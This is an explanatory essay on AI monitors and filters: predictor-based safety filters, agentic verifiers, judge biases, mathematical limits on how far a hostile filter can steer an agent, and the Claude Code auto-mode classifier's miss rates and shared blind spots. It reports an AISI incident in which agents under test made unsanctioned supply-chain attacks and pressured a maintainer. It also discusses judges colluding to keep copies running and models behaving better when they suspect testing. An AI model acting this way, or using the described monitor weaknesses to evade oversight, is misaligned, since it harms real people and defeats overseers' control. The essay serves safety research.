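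Their remedies for self-fulfilling forecasts have changed. In 2025 they proposed asking the predictor about an imaginary world in which nobody sees its answer. This removes the answer's influence, but the forecast may be wrong about the real world, where people do see it. In the 2026 version, the predictor takes the effect of its answer into account. The surrounding code looks for an answer that would still be correct once published. If there are several, it chooses by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lowest risk of harm. In the bank example, it would announce 2%. The system still influences what happens, but it follows a rule that people chose.

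A filter's verdicts change the world, since a blocked command does not run. The problem is more manageable in this role because the filter can estimate the probability of harm both if the command runs and if it does not. LawZero uses the same comparison to decide whether Scientist AI should release its own answers. In its example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer. The comparison works best when doing nothing is safe. If a migration has already taken the website down, blocking the next command can do more harm than running it.

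### What the guarantees leave to be checked

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises a 2025 result by Bengio and others about filters that reject an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm. The result provides an upper limit on the true probability of harm, which holds with high probability however much data the system has seen. It requires the system to consider the true theory of the world and initially give it a probability above zero. If the true theory is missing, the result provides no limit on the risk.

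According to the critique, checking this condition is about as hard as the original problem. To know that one of the filter's theories is right about everything relevant to harm, developers would have to show that the filter's model of the world is adequate. They wanted the guarantee because they could not show that. In the migration, every theory the filter considers might assume that the nightly backup runs. If someone switched the backup off last month, the filter could be cautious about every theory it has and still approve a disastrous deletion.

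This objection does not apply directly to the July 2026 theorem, which uses different conditions, but a similar one does. The theorem replaces the question of whether training will produce a dangerous predictor with the question of whether C and R are small. That is still progress, because researchers can look for evidence about C and R, for example by testing whether features visible during training predict which models behave dangerously. The critique treats the earlier result as a sound first step whose conditions need work.

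### From a predictor to an agent in one loop

A short program can turn a good predictor into an agent. For the database migration, it would need only four steps:

1. List the commands available.
2. For each one, ask the predictor how likely the migration is to succeed if that command runs next.
3. Run the command with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the next question and start again.

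The same method turns a table of action values into a policy. It would work for any goal the user can describe, including a harmful one. If there are too many possible actions to list, a second model would have to suggest them.

The 2025 proposal warns that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, then carry out the answers, and that feeding in new observations would make the combined system aware of its situation. As a defence, it suggests having another copy of Scientist AI judge whether each question or answer is too risky. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that this leaves a governance problem, because no result about how developers trained a predictor can stop somebody from putting it in a loop.

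The dispute goes back to at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky worked. One of his objections, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. He pointed out that Google Maps plans routes far better than a person does, but doesn't seek to maximise any quantity. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky called such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". This name emphasises planning, which tools and agents both do, rather than who carries out the plan.

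Karnofsky's example of Google Maps supports both sides. Google Maps has never steered drivers toward a destination of its own, and making it better at finding routes has not changed that. But if someone connects it to a self-driving car, the combined system will drive wherever the user chooses, without any change to the route planner.

The loop is a reason to control who can query a filter and what the surrounding code does with its answers, but it does not show that the filter has goals. In the migration loop, the aim of completing the migration comes from the question in step 2, and the predictor would answer equally well if asked how likely the migration was to fail. A strong filter without goals could therefore be dangerous if misused, without any risk that it would deceive the people who use it as a filter.

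### Judges that plan their own checks

Developers mostly use language models as filters, often of the same kind as the agents they check, rather than systems like Scientist AI. These models were trained to imitate people and to win approval. LawZero blames both kinds of training for unintended goals, so its safety case for Scientist AI does not apply to them.

Some of these judges now work like agents. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to check solutions to mathematics problems. As the forward agent, the model starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the one before. As the backward agent, it starts from the final answer and checks whether the solution meets every condition in the problem. In both roles, it writes a plan of what to check, works through the plan, running Python code when it needs to calculate,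 and then gives a verdict of true or false. The probability it assigns to "true" is the score.

The model was first trained to imitate about 15,000 examples of checking, selected because they reached the right verdict. It then practised on 50,000 more by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows how often different judges picked a correct solution from 128 candidates on four sets of problems.

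| Judge | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic verifier, 4 billion parameters | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning in text only | 72.4% | 92.2% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| Reward model scoring each step, 7 billion | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Reward model scoring whole answers, 70 billion | 55.4% | 91.5% | 44.4% | 40.0% |

The small model judged better than a reward model more than 17 times its size on all four sets because it planned its checks and used tools. Its gain over the same kind of model reasoning without tools was largest on AIME, a hard math competition. That set has only 30 problems, and the model chose correctly on 16 of them, compared with 11 without tools. A conventional reward model did better on the easy problems of GSM8K.

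This judge has more of the three pillars than a reward model that only outputs a score. It can run code, which is an affordance, and reinforcement learning favoured whatever steps led to a correct verdict. In a limited sense, then, it chooses its steps for their effects, but only for their effects on the verdict. The reward depended on whether the verdict matched an answer the researchers already knew, not on what anyone did with the verdict afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the judge no direct reason to approve or reject a solution in order to bring about a later outcome.

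Other ways of training a judge would give it such a reason. Suppose a company rewards its migration filter whenever the week ends without an incident. The filter could earn that reward by spotting dangerous commands, but also by blocking so much that the engineers postpone the migration, or by approving commands that hide the signs of an incident. The same concern applies to judges that write criticism for the proposer to act on. Zhang and colleagues also used their verifier this way, but in training they still rewarded it for its verdict. If developers instead rewarded a critic for how much the score of the proposer's next answer improved, they would be training it to influence the proposer.

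Whether a filter plans matters less than what its plans are for. A filter can plan an investigation of a migration script, with dozens of tests in an isolated copy of the database, and have no preference about whether the migration goes ahead. The tools do add risk if the filter has other aims, though an isolated copy of the database gives it much less to work with than the live one.

### Leanings and goals

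Language-model judges are biased even when nobody has given them goals. Zhang and colleagues note that language models learn mostly from correct or nearly correct solutions, so they are easily misled by wrong ones that look plausible. In their example, an ordinary judge follows a flawed solution step by step, adopts its mistake and approves it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that the wording of a user's message affects how much a model tells the user what they want to hear. A judge asked to confirm that a script is safe may therefore be more lenient than one asked whether it is safe.

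Reward models have leanings too, such as a possible bias towards long answers, which Gao and colleagues described. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson and colleagues found that language models tend to pick the answer they judge best, whichever model wrote it. That may be good judgement, but one checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted a much larger share of a stronger model's wrong answers than of a weaker model's. If a judge favours fluent writing, it will be most lenient towards the stronger models, which most need watching.

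These biases need not be goals. A reward model that overrates long answers does so regardless of what happens to them afterwards, and it would not take a short-term loss to get more long answers written. Like any other predictable error, such a bias does harm because search and training can exploit it.

Other leanings would be harder to dismiss. For example, a judge might favour plans that it recognised as the work of another copy of itself. If it did so only because familiar phrasing seemed clearer, this would be another stylistic bias. But if it approved a copy's harmful plan because the company would shut that copy down after a rejection, it would be choosing its verdict to keep the copy running. The two judges could have the same approval rates on an ordinary test.

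Developers can separate these explanations by keeping the plan fixed and changing one thing around it. They could show the judge the same migration script in its original wording and in a paraphrase, and attribute it sometimes to the judge's own model and sometimes to a rival. If a difference in verdicts disappears with the paraphrase, that suggests the judge was responding to style. Developers could also change only what the judge is told about the consequences of its verdict, saying in one version that a rejection will be filed and in the other that it will end the proposer's deployment. Neither consequence affects how likely the script is to lose data, so a judge that only predicts data loss should give the same verdict in both versions.

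This is a rough, practical version of consequence invariance. Bengio and colleagues warn that their exact property is hard to confirm from a system's behaviour. The rough version has other limits. A capable judge may realise that the stated consequences are invented, and if developers have also asked it to weigh the downsides of blocking, it may be right to change its verdict.

### A model that could tell right from wrong

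An incident at AISI shows how much a model's actions can differ from its judgement. The institute tests whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks, and it deliberately gives them access to the open internet and turns off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on July 28 its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Some of the agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the institute's technical report as listing 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them.

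In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge through a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other programs rely on. It submitted such code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The technical report left open how far the model had recognised that it was dealing with real people.

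In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make the model attack less often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked about it separately.

The model therefore had much of the knowledge a filter needs, and acted against it. An agent's sensible answers about what would be wrong to do are evidence that it can plan and that it knows what people consider harmful. They are not a good reason to trust the agent, because they are weak evidence about which actions it will choose in the middle of a difficult task.

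The result is partly encouraging for using the same model only as a judge. If a second copy with no challenge to solve had been asked about each action before it ran, it would presumably have objected to many of the attacks. If a model attempts an attack in 10% of its runs and a separate copy catches 80% of the attempts, attacks get through in 2% of runs. A company could gain this protection without a better model by having a separate copy judge each action.

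How much a judge would help depends on why the model attacked. In an assessment of other cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic identified two recurring faults. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. A judge has no such task, so it may be largely free of this fault. The other was biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A judge that reads the agent's own account of events could make the same mistake. Suppose that half the attempted attacks come from misreading the situation, and that the judge shares the misreading every time. If it caught 80% of the other half, it would catch only 40% overall, and attacks would get through in 6% of runs instead of 2%.

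The judge should therefore see the evidence itself, such as the server's address and the name of the project's maintainer, and not only the agent's summary. The replay also suggests that correcting the facts is not always enough, since the model attacked just as often after AISI told it the target was real. It may not have believed this, or may have believed it and attacked anyway.

AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay and more often said that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they thought they were being watched. The problem is not limited to one company's models. In simulations that AISI reported in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

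A model that recognises tests also makes the evidence about judges harder to interpret. Mythos 5's answers to the separate questions affected no one, whereas a judge's verdict on a live command is an action with consequences. To find out whether a model judges as well in real use as it does in conversation, developers have to examine its live verdicts, for instance by mixing commands known to be harmful into ordinary traffic so that the judge can't tell they are tests.

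## When can a monitor be treated as a low-risk component?

A monitor can cause harm by steering the system it watches, or it can fail to stop harm the system would have done anyway. The harm it can cause by steering depends on how much influence it has. For some kinds of filter, we can calculate a limit on that influence that holds even if the filter is highly capable and hostile.

### Choosing among whole plans

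Suppose a proposer writes n independent plans for the database migration, and a hostile filter picks the one to run. The filter can pick a disastrous plan only if the proposer has written one. If each plan has probability p of being disastrous, the chance that any of the n is disastrous is at most p added up n times, so

chance that the filter picks a disastrous plan ≤ n × p

A filter that chooses from n plans can make any single plan, or any type of plan, at most n times as likely as it was under the proposer. This limit applies to best-of-n and every other way of choosing, because it doesn't depend on how plans are scored. If one in 100,000 of the proposer's plans would expose customers' passwords, a filter choosing from ten plans can raise that risk to at most one in 10,000. A more intelligent filter would be better at recognising a harmful plan, but it couldn't make the proposer produce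 one more often.

The n-fold limit also bounds the effect of a filter's unintentional errors. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge a selection method by its win rate, the chance that the output it picks is truly better than a random output from the proposer. If a filter misorders a share ε of random pairs of outputs, one of their lemmas and the n-fold limit together imply that the chosen output's true win rate is at most n × ε below the win rate calculated from the filter's scores.

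With ε at 0.1% and ten draws, the win rate is 91% when measured by the filter's scores, and the true win rate is at least 90%. With 100 draws, the measured rate rises to 99%, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 89%. With 500 draws, the guaranteed minimum is about 50%, the win rate of a plan picked at random.

Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n is as good as any method when judged by win rate, provided that the developer chooses n well. Huang and colleagues had found it inferior when judged by average reward. But win rate ignores how much worse the losing plan is, which matters for safety. A plan that runs slightly slower than a random one counts as one loss, and so does a plan that destroys the database. Sriraman and Block also prove that a filter can rank almost every pair correctly while the loss in true reward is arbitrarily large.

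### Choosing at every step

A filter that chooses among n candidates at each step can multiply the probability of a particular choice by up to n every time. Over T steps, the limit on a whole sequence becomes

n × n × … × n = nᵀ

A hostile filter that chooses among four candidate commands at each of 50 steps could multiply the risk of disaster by at most 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰. If it had to choose among four complete plans of 50 commands, it could multiply the risk by at most four, although the proposer writes 200 commands in either case.

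A factor of 10³⁰ is the upper limit, but much smaller factors are enough to do harm. Suppose a migration takes 50 steps, and at each step the proposer is equally likely to write a command with broad permissions or one with narrow permissions. Suppose also that an intruder could later take over the server only if at least 40 of the commands used broad permissions. Without a filter, the server ends up exposed in about one in 84,000 migrations. If a filter chooses from four candidates at each step and picks a broad one whenever there is one, it picks a broad command 94% of the time, and the server ends up exposed in more than 99.9% of migrations. No single choice looks suspicious, because the proposer writes broad commands half the time anyway.

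Choosing among candidates can multiply the risk by a very large factor only when the harm requires a combination of many choices. The increase is much smaller when a single step can cause the harm. If each command has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing passwords, whatever came before it, 50 commands carry a risk of about one in 20,000. Choosing among four candidates for each command can raise this to at most one in 5,000.

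To make its choices consistently lead towards the harm, the filter has to know which candidate does so at each point. An ideal step filter needs the same competence. Planning competence therefore turns most directly into influence in a step filter that selects among candidates. A filter that planned well could use nearly all of its influence, while one with random errors would waste most of it.

### Filters that rarely block

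A veto filter has much less room to steer. Suppose that it accepts at least 99% of the proposer's suggestions in every state the system can reach, and that the proposer makes a fresh suggestion after each block. Blocking some actions makes the others more common, but only slightly:

new probability of an action ≤ proposer's probability ÷ 0.99

At each step, the filter can raise the probability of a harmful sequence by about 1%, so over 100 steps it can multiply that probability by at most (1/0.99)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. If an unfiltered migration would end in disaster once in 10,000 attempts, even a filter designed by an enemy could raise the risk only to about once in 3,700. This limit includes harm the filter causes by blocking useful steps, such as a backup.

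So the worst veto filter of this kind is not much worse than having no filter. Its main danger is what it lets through, especially if a company gives the agent wider permissions because it trusts the filter. An agent with access only to test data may do little damage unsupervised. If the company then connects it to the live database and the filter misses most harmful commands, the filter has contributed to the harm without steering the agent.

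The limit weakens as tasks get longer. Over 1,000 steps, a filter that accepts 99% of suggestions could multiply a risk by about 23,000. It would have to accept 99.9% to keep the factor at 2.7.

The filter's 99% acceptance rate also has to hold in every state, not just on average. Suppose a filter accepts everything for 996 steps of a 1,000-step task and blocks 90% of suggestions at the other four. Its average acceptance rate is above 99.6%, but at each of those four steps it can make its preferred action ten times as likely, for a total factor of 10,000. If it had spread the same number of blocks evenly, the factor would have been about 37. To find out how far a veto filter could steer, developers should therefore look for places where its blocks cluster.

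The calculation also assumes that a block leads to another suggestion. If a block stops the task instead, a filter that blocks 1% of suggestions at each step could halt 63% of migrations within 100 steps, perhaps leaving the website down.

### What the limits share with quantilizers

These limits have the same basis as the limit for quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions an ordinary source would take. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them in 2015. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that choosing from the top 10% of these actions does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as following the source. No other strategy with the same cap on harm does better at the stated goal.

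A veto filter that accepts 99% of suggestions works like a quantilizer that keeps the top 99%. Choosing one plan from 100 has the same cap as keeping the top 1%: no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the proposer. In each case, the system's safety comes from staying close to the proposer's usual output and depends little on the filter's goals.

Taylor's proposal also answers an objection to systems that aim for results that are good enough. Such a system might build a second AI that pursues the goal without restraint, since the result would certainly be good enough. A quantilizer would rarely do this if its source rarely did. It was safer to assume this about the source in 2015 than it is now, because coding agents now routinely hand parts of their work to other agents. A source modelled on them would often start another agent.

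MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions, which fits the growth from n to nᵀ. A quantilizer that kept the top 10% at each of 50 steps could make a sequence up to 10⁵⁰ times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated decisions and gives an efficient method for calculating the resulting policy. It assumes that the hidden costs of different decisions are independent. That assumption suits commands that each carry their own small risk, but it would not suit the example of broad permissions, where the harm depends on the whole sequence.

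### Where the limits give no comfort

A low cap on a filter's influence is little evidence that the system is safe if the agent proposing the actions is already risky, because even a small multiple of a large risk is large. For example, if an agent attempts an attack in 10% of its runs, a hostile filter that chose among four runs could select an attack 34% of the time.

A capable language model can be a risky source of actions even when it has learned from people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expects little benefit from applying a quantilizer to a model that generates actions. Asking the model to imitate a very capable agent would make it more useful, but the actions of such agents are riskier as a class, and some of the agents it might imitate could be deceptive. Developers would also lose the guarantee that compares the system's actions with those of ordinary people. The quantilizer's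 selection would add little by comparison, so a developer might do better to use a larger model.

Training the proposer on the filter's choices removes the limits, because the filter then changes what the proposer suggests. Suppose developers let a filter choose the best of four plans, train the proposer until it produces the chosen plans as often as the filter chose them, and repeat. Each round can make a type of plan four times as common, so ten rounds allow a factor of about a million, and 50 rounds allow the same 10³⁰ as 50 filtered steps. A company that first uses a monitor only to block commands, and later trains its agent on the monitor's records, has given the monitor a much more powerful role.

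A filter can also influence the proposer through the explanations it gives for blocking actions. Many filters give such explanations, and a hostile one could write anything in them, including instructions to the proposer. This could violate the limits' assumption that each new suggestion is independent of the filter. Developers could reduce this influence by making the filter pick its reason from a fixed list.

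Even a monitor that can plan as well as the agent it watches adds little risk of its own if it can only block actions, accepts nearly all of them in every state, sends the agent no free text and never trains it. How much of the agent's own risk remains depends on what the monitor misses, which has to be measured.

### The classifier in Claude Code

Auto mode in Claude Code is a widely used example of a monitor that can do little except block actions. According to Anthropic, a classifier replaces most requests for the user's permission. The classifier does not check actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files and searching code, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. It checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and handing work to another agent.

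The classifier in that account was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model working from written instructions. It received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's messages or its tool results. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so that the agent could not persuade the classifier that a dangerous command was fine, and removed the tool results because files and web pages may contain hostile instructions.

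Giving the classifier less information also made it more accurate. It did worse on the test of overstepping when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results. A version given only the proposed actions missed the fewest violations, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, the classifier's input now also shows which changes are unsaved before the agent runs a command that could discard them, and whether a destination for code is public or private. The announcement does not name the model behind the classifier.

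The classifier's needless-block rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. If the blocks were spread evenly, a filter with this rate could multiply a risk by at most about 1.5 over 100 actions. But the figure is an average for a classifier that is working properly, so it does not cap the block rate in every state. The agent also reads the reasons given for the blocks. The system turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which limits how long a faulty classifier could obstruct the work.

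The 17% miss rate is much less precise because it comes from only 52 cases. About nine misses out of 52 is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion or an overwritten history, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier needed to judge more accurately what the user had agreed to, and greater skill at planning would probably not help with that.

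Some correct blocks depend on the same comparison. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier compared the role with the request and blocked the action. A rule against administrative roles would also have caught the mistake, but it would have blocked every legitimate use of those roles.

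### Compared with human approval

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Many users had already abandoned careful approval before auto mode became the default, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic also tested how well people review permission requests. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

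The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' block rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

The study probably understates how well people would do with their own work at stake, since the testers used an artificial set-up and had nothing to lose. It measures the approvals people give while busy with something else. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

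Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode's figure would be lower if more of its sessions were flagged for trivial reasons.

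Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also found weaknesses when it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the stronger version caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had learned from.

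In another independent test, testers tried to hijack Anthropic's newest models through hostile instructions in web pages and other content. None of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% had succeeded with no safeguards. Nearly all the protection in that test therefore came from the proposer, and the filter had almost nothing to catch.

### Blind spots that a second check shares

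The August figures also show that a human reviewer would have added little to the classifier. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Inattentive reviewers added even less than their average catch rate suggests. They caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. Some commands may have looked less alarming, which would make them harder for both the reviewers and the classifier to catch.

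Han works out what shared blind spots do to a chain of checks. Suppose that a share g of the proposer's outputs is good, that every check passes them, and that a share b of the bad ones gets past every check of this kind. However many such checks a developer adds, the share of good outputs among those that pass them all cannot exceed

g ÷ (g + (1 − g) × b)

If 90% of an agent's commands are good and the checks never catch a fifth of the bad ones, at most 97.8% of the commands that pass will be good. Adding a hundred more checks that miss the same bad commands cannot raise that limit.

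Even when no error is certain to pass, the benefit of extra checks shrinks quickly. In one of Han's examples, half of the proposer's answers are right and each check catches 70% of the wrong ones on average, but two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 95.3% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 99.8% if the checks were independent. With ten checks, a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 3,000.

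Extra checks can make the accepted answers worse if they sometimes reject correct ones. Han gives a case in which each check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, yet after enough checks almost all the remaining answers are wrong. This happens when answers that nearly always pass are more common among the wrong answers than among the correct ones. Later checks then remove a larger share of the remaining correct answers than of the remaining wrong ones.

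These are calculations, but Han also cites two measurements. Tsui (2025) tested 14 open models and found that, on average, they failed to catch 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when these were presented as someone else's. Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine leading models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

Tsui's result gives some reason to think a separate copy of a model could work as the monitor, since the copy would see the agent's work as someone else's. Claude Code's classifier comes from the same family of models as the agent, but it does not read the agent's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat mistakes made there. Han recommends checks that differ in more basic ways, by using another family of models, another source of evidence or an ordinary software tool. In the migration, a program that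 counts the rows in both databases would share few blind spots with any language model.

Anthropic also uses the proposer itself as a monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes asking Claude, after each response, to briefly assess whether the user may be seeking something harmful. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, 94% of the high-priority ones, and 1% of harmless conversations.

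The comparison cannot reveal blind spots that the model shares with the stronger classifier, because a conversation that both missed would not count against either. However, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so its blind spots must differ somewhat from theirs. Because the method looks for misuse by users, the figures do not show how well a model would report its own misconduct. Whatever led the model to misbehave could also affect its report.

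### Monitors that look inside

Monitors that watch advanced agents may become less effective even if nobody changes them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

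AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make this review possible are weakening.

Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

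The classifier in Claude Code does not read the agent's reasoning, so this change affects it less directly. But Anthropic presents monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. An action monitor can catch a harmful command even when the agent conceals its purpose, but detecting a harmful purpose behind innocent-looking commands can require reading the reasoning. If the written reasoning becomes less informative, harm spread over many such commands gets harder to detect, and the classifier alone may not make up for it.

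Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity. Such a monitor has access to evidence that the model's words may leave out, so it should share fewer blind spots with monitors that read text. Anthropic already runs some in production, but in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence.

### Kinds of filter compared

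The table rates six kinds of filter. Influence is the most a hostile version of the filter could do, n is the number of candidates, and T is the number of steps.

| Kind of filter | Competence required | Influence | Exposure to selection pressure | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Low, since it applies fixed rules | Small, if people check its verdicts with other checkers | High, but it withstands strong search | Someone wrote the wrong formal statement |
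| Fixed safety rule, such as requiring a backup before a deletion | Low | Small, if it rarely blocks | Low to moderate, from agents that try other routes | Harm that nobody anticipated |
| Monitor that only blocks | Moderate, and higher if the proposer can disguise harm | Small, if it accepts nearly everything in every state | Moderate, from repeated attempts | Missed harm, especially where it shares the proposer's blind spots |
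| Selecting filter for whole plans | High, if it judges plans by their consequences | Multiplies a risk by up to n | Grows with n | Choosing a plan that it overrates |
| Selecting filter for single steps | Very high with a weak proposer, and close to planning | Multiplies a risk by up to nᵀ | High, because it selects at every step | Steering the task through many small choices, by design or through a consistent bias |
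| Reward model used in training | Moderate for ordinary outputs, and high if it must withstand long training | No fixed limit | Very high | The proposer learns to trigger its errors |
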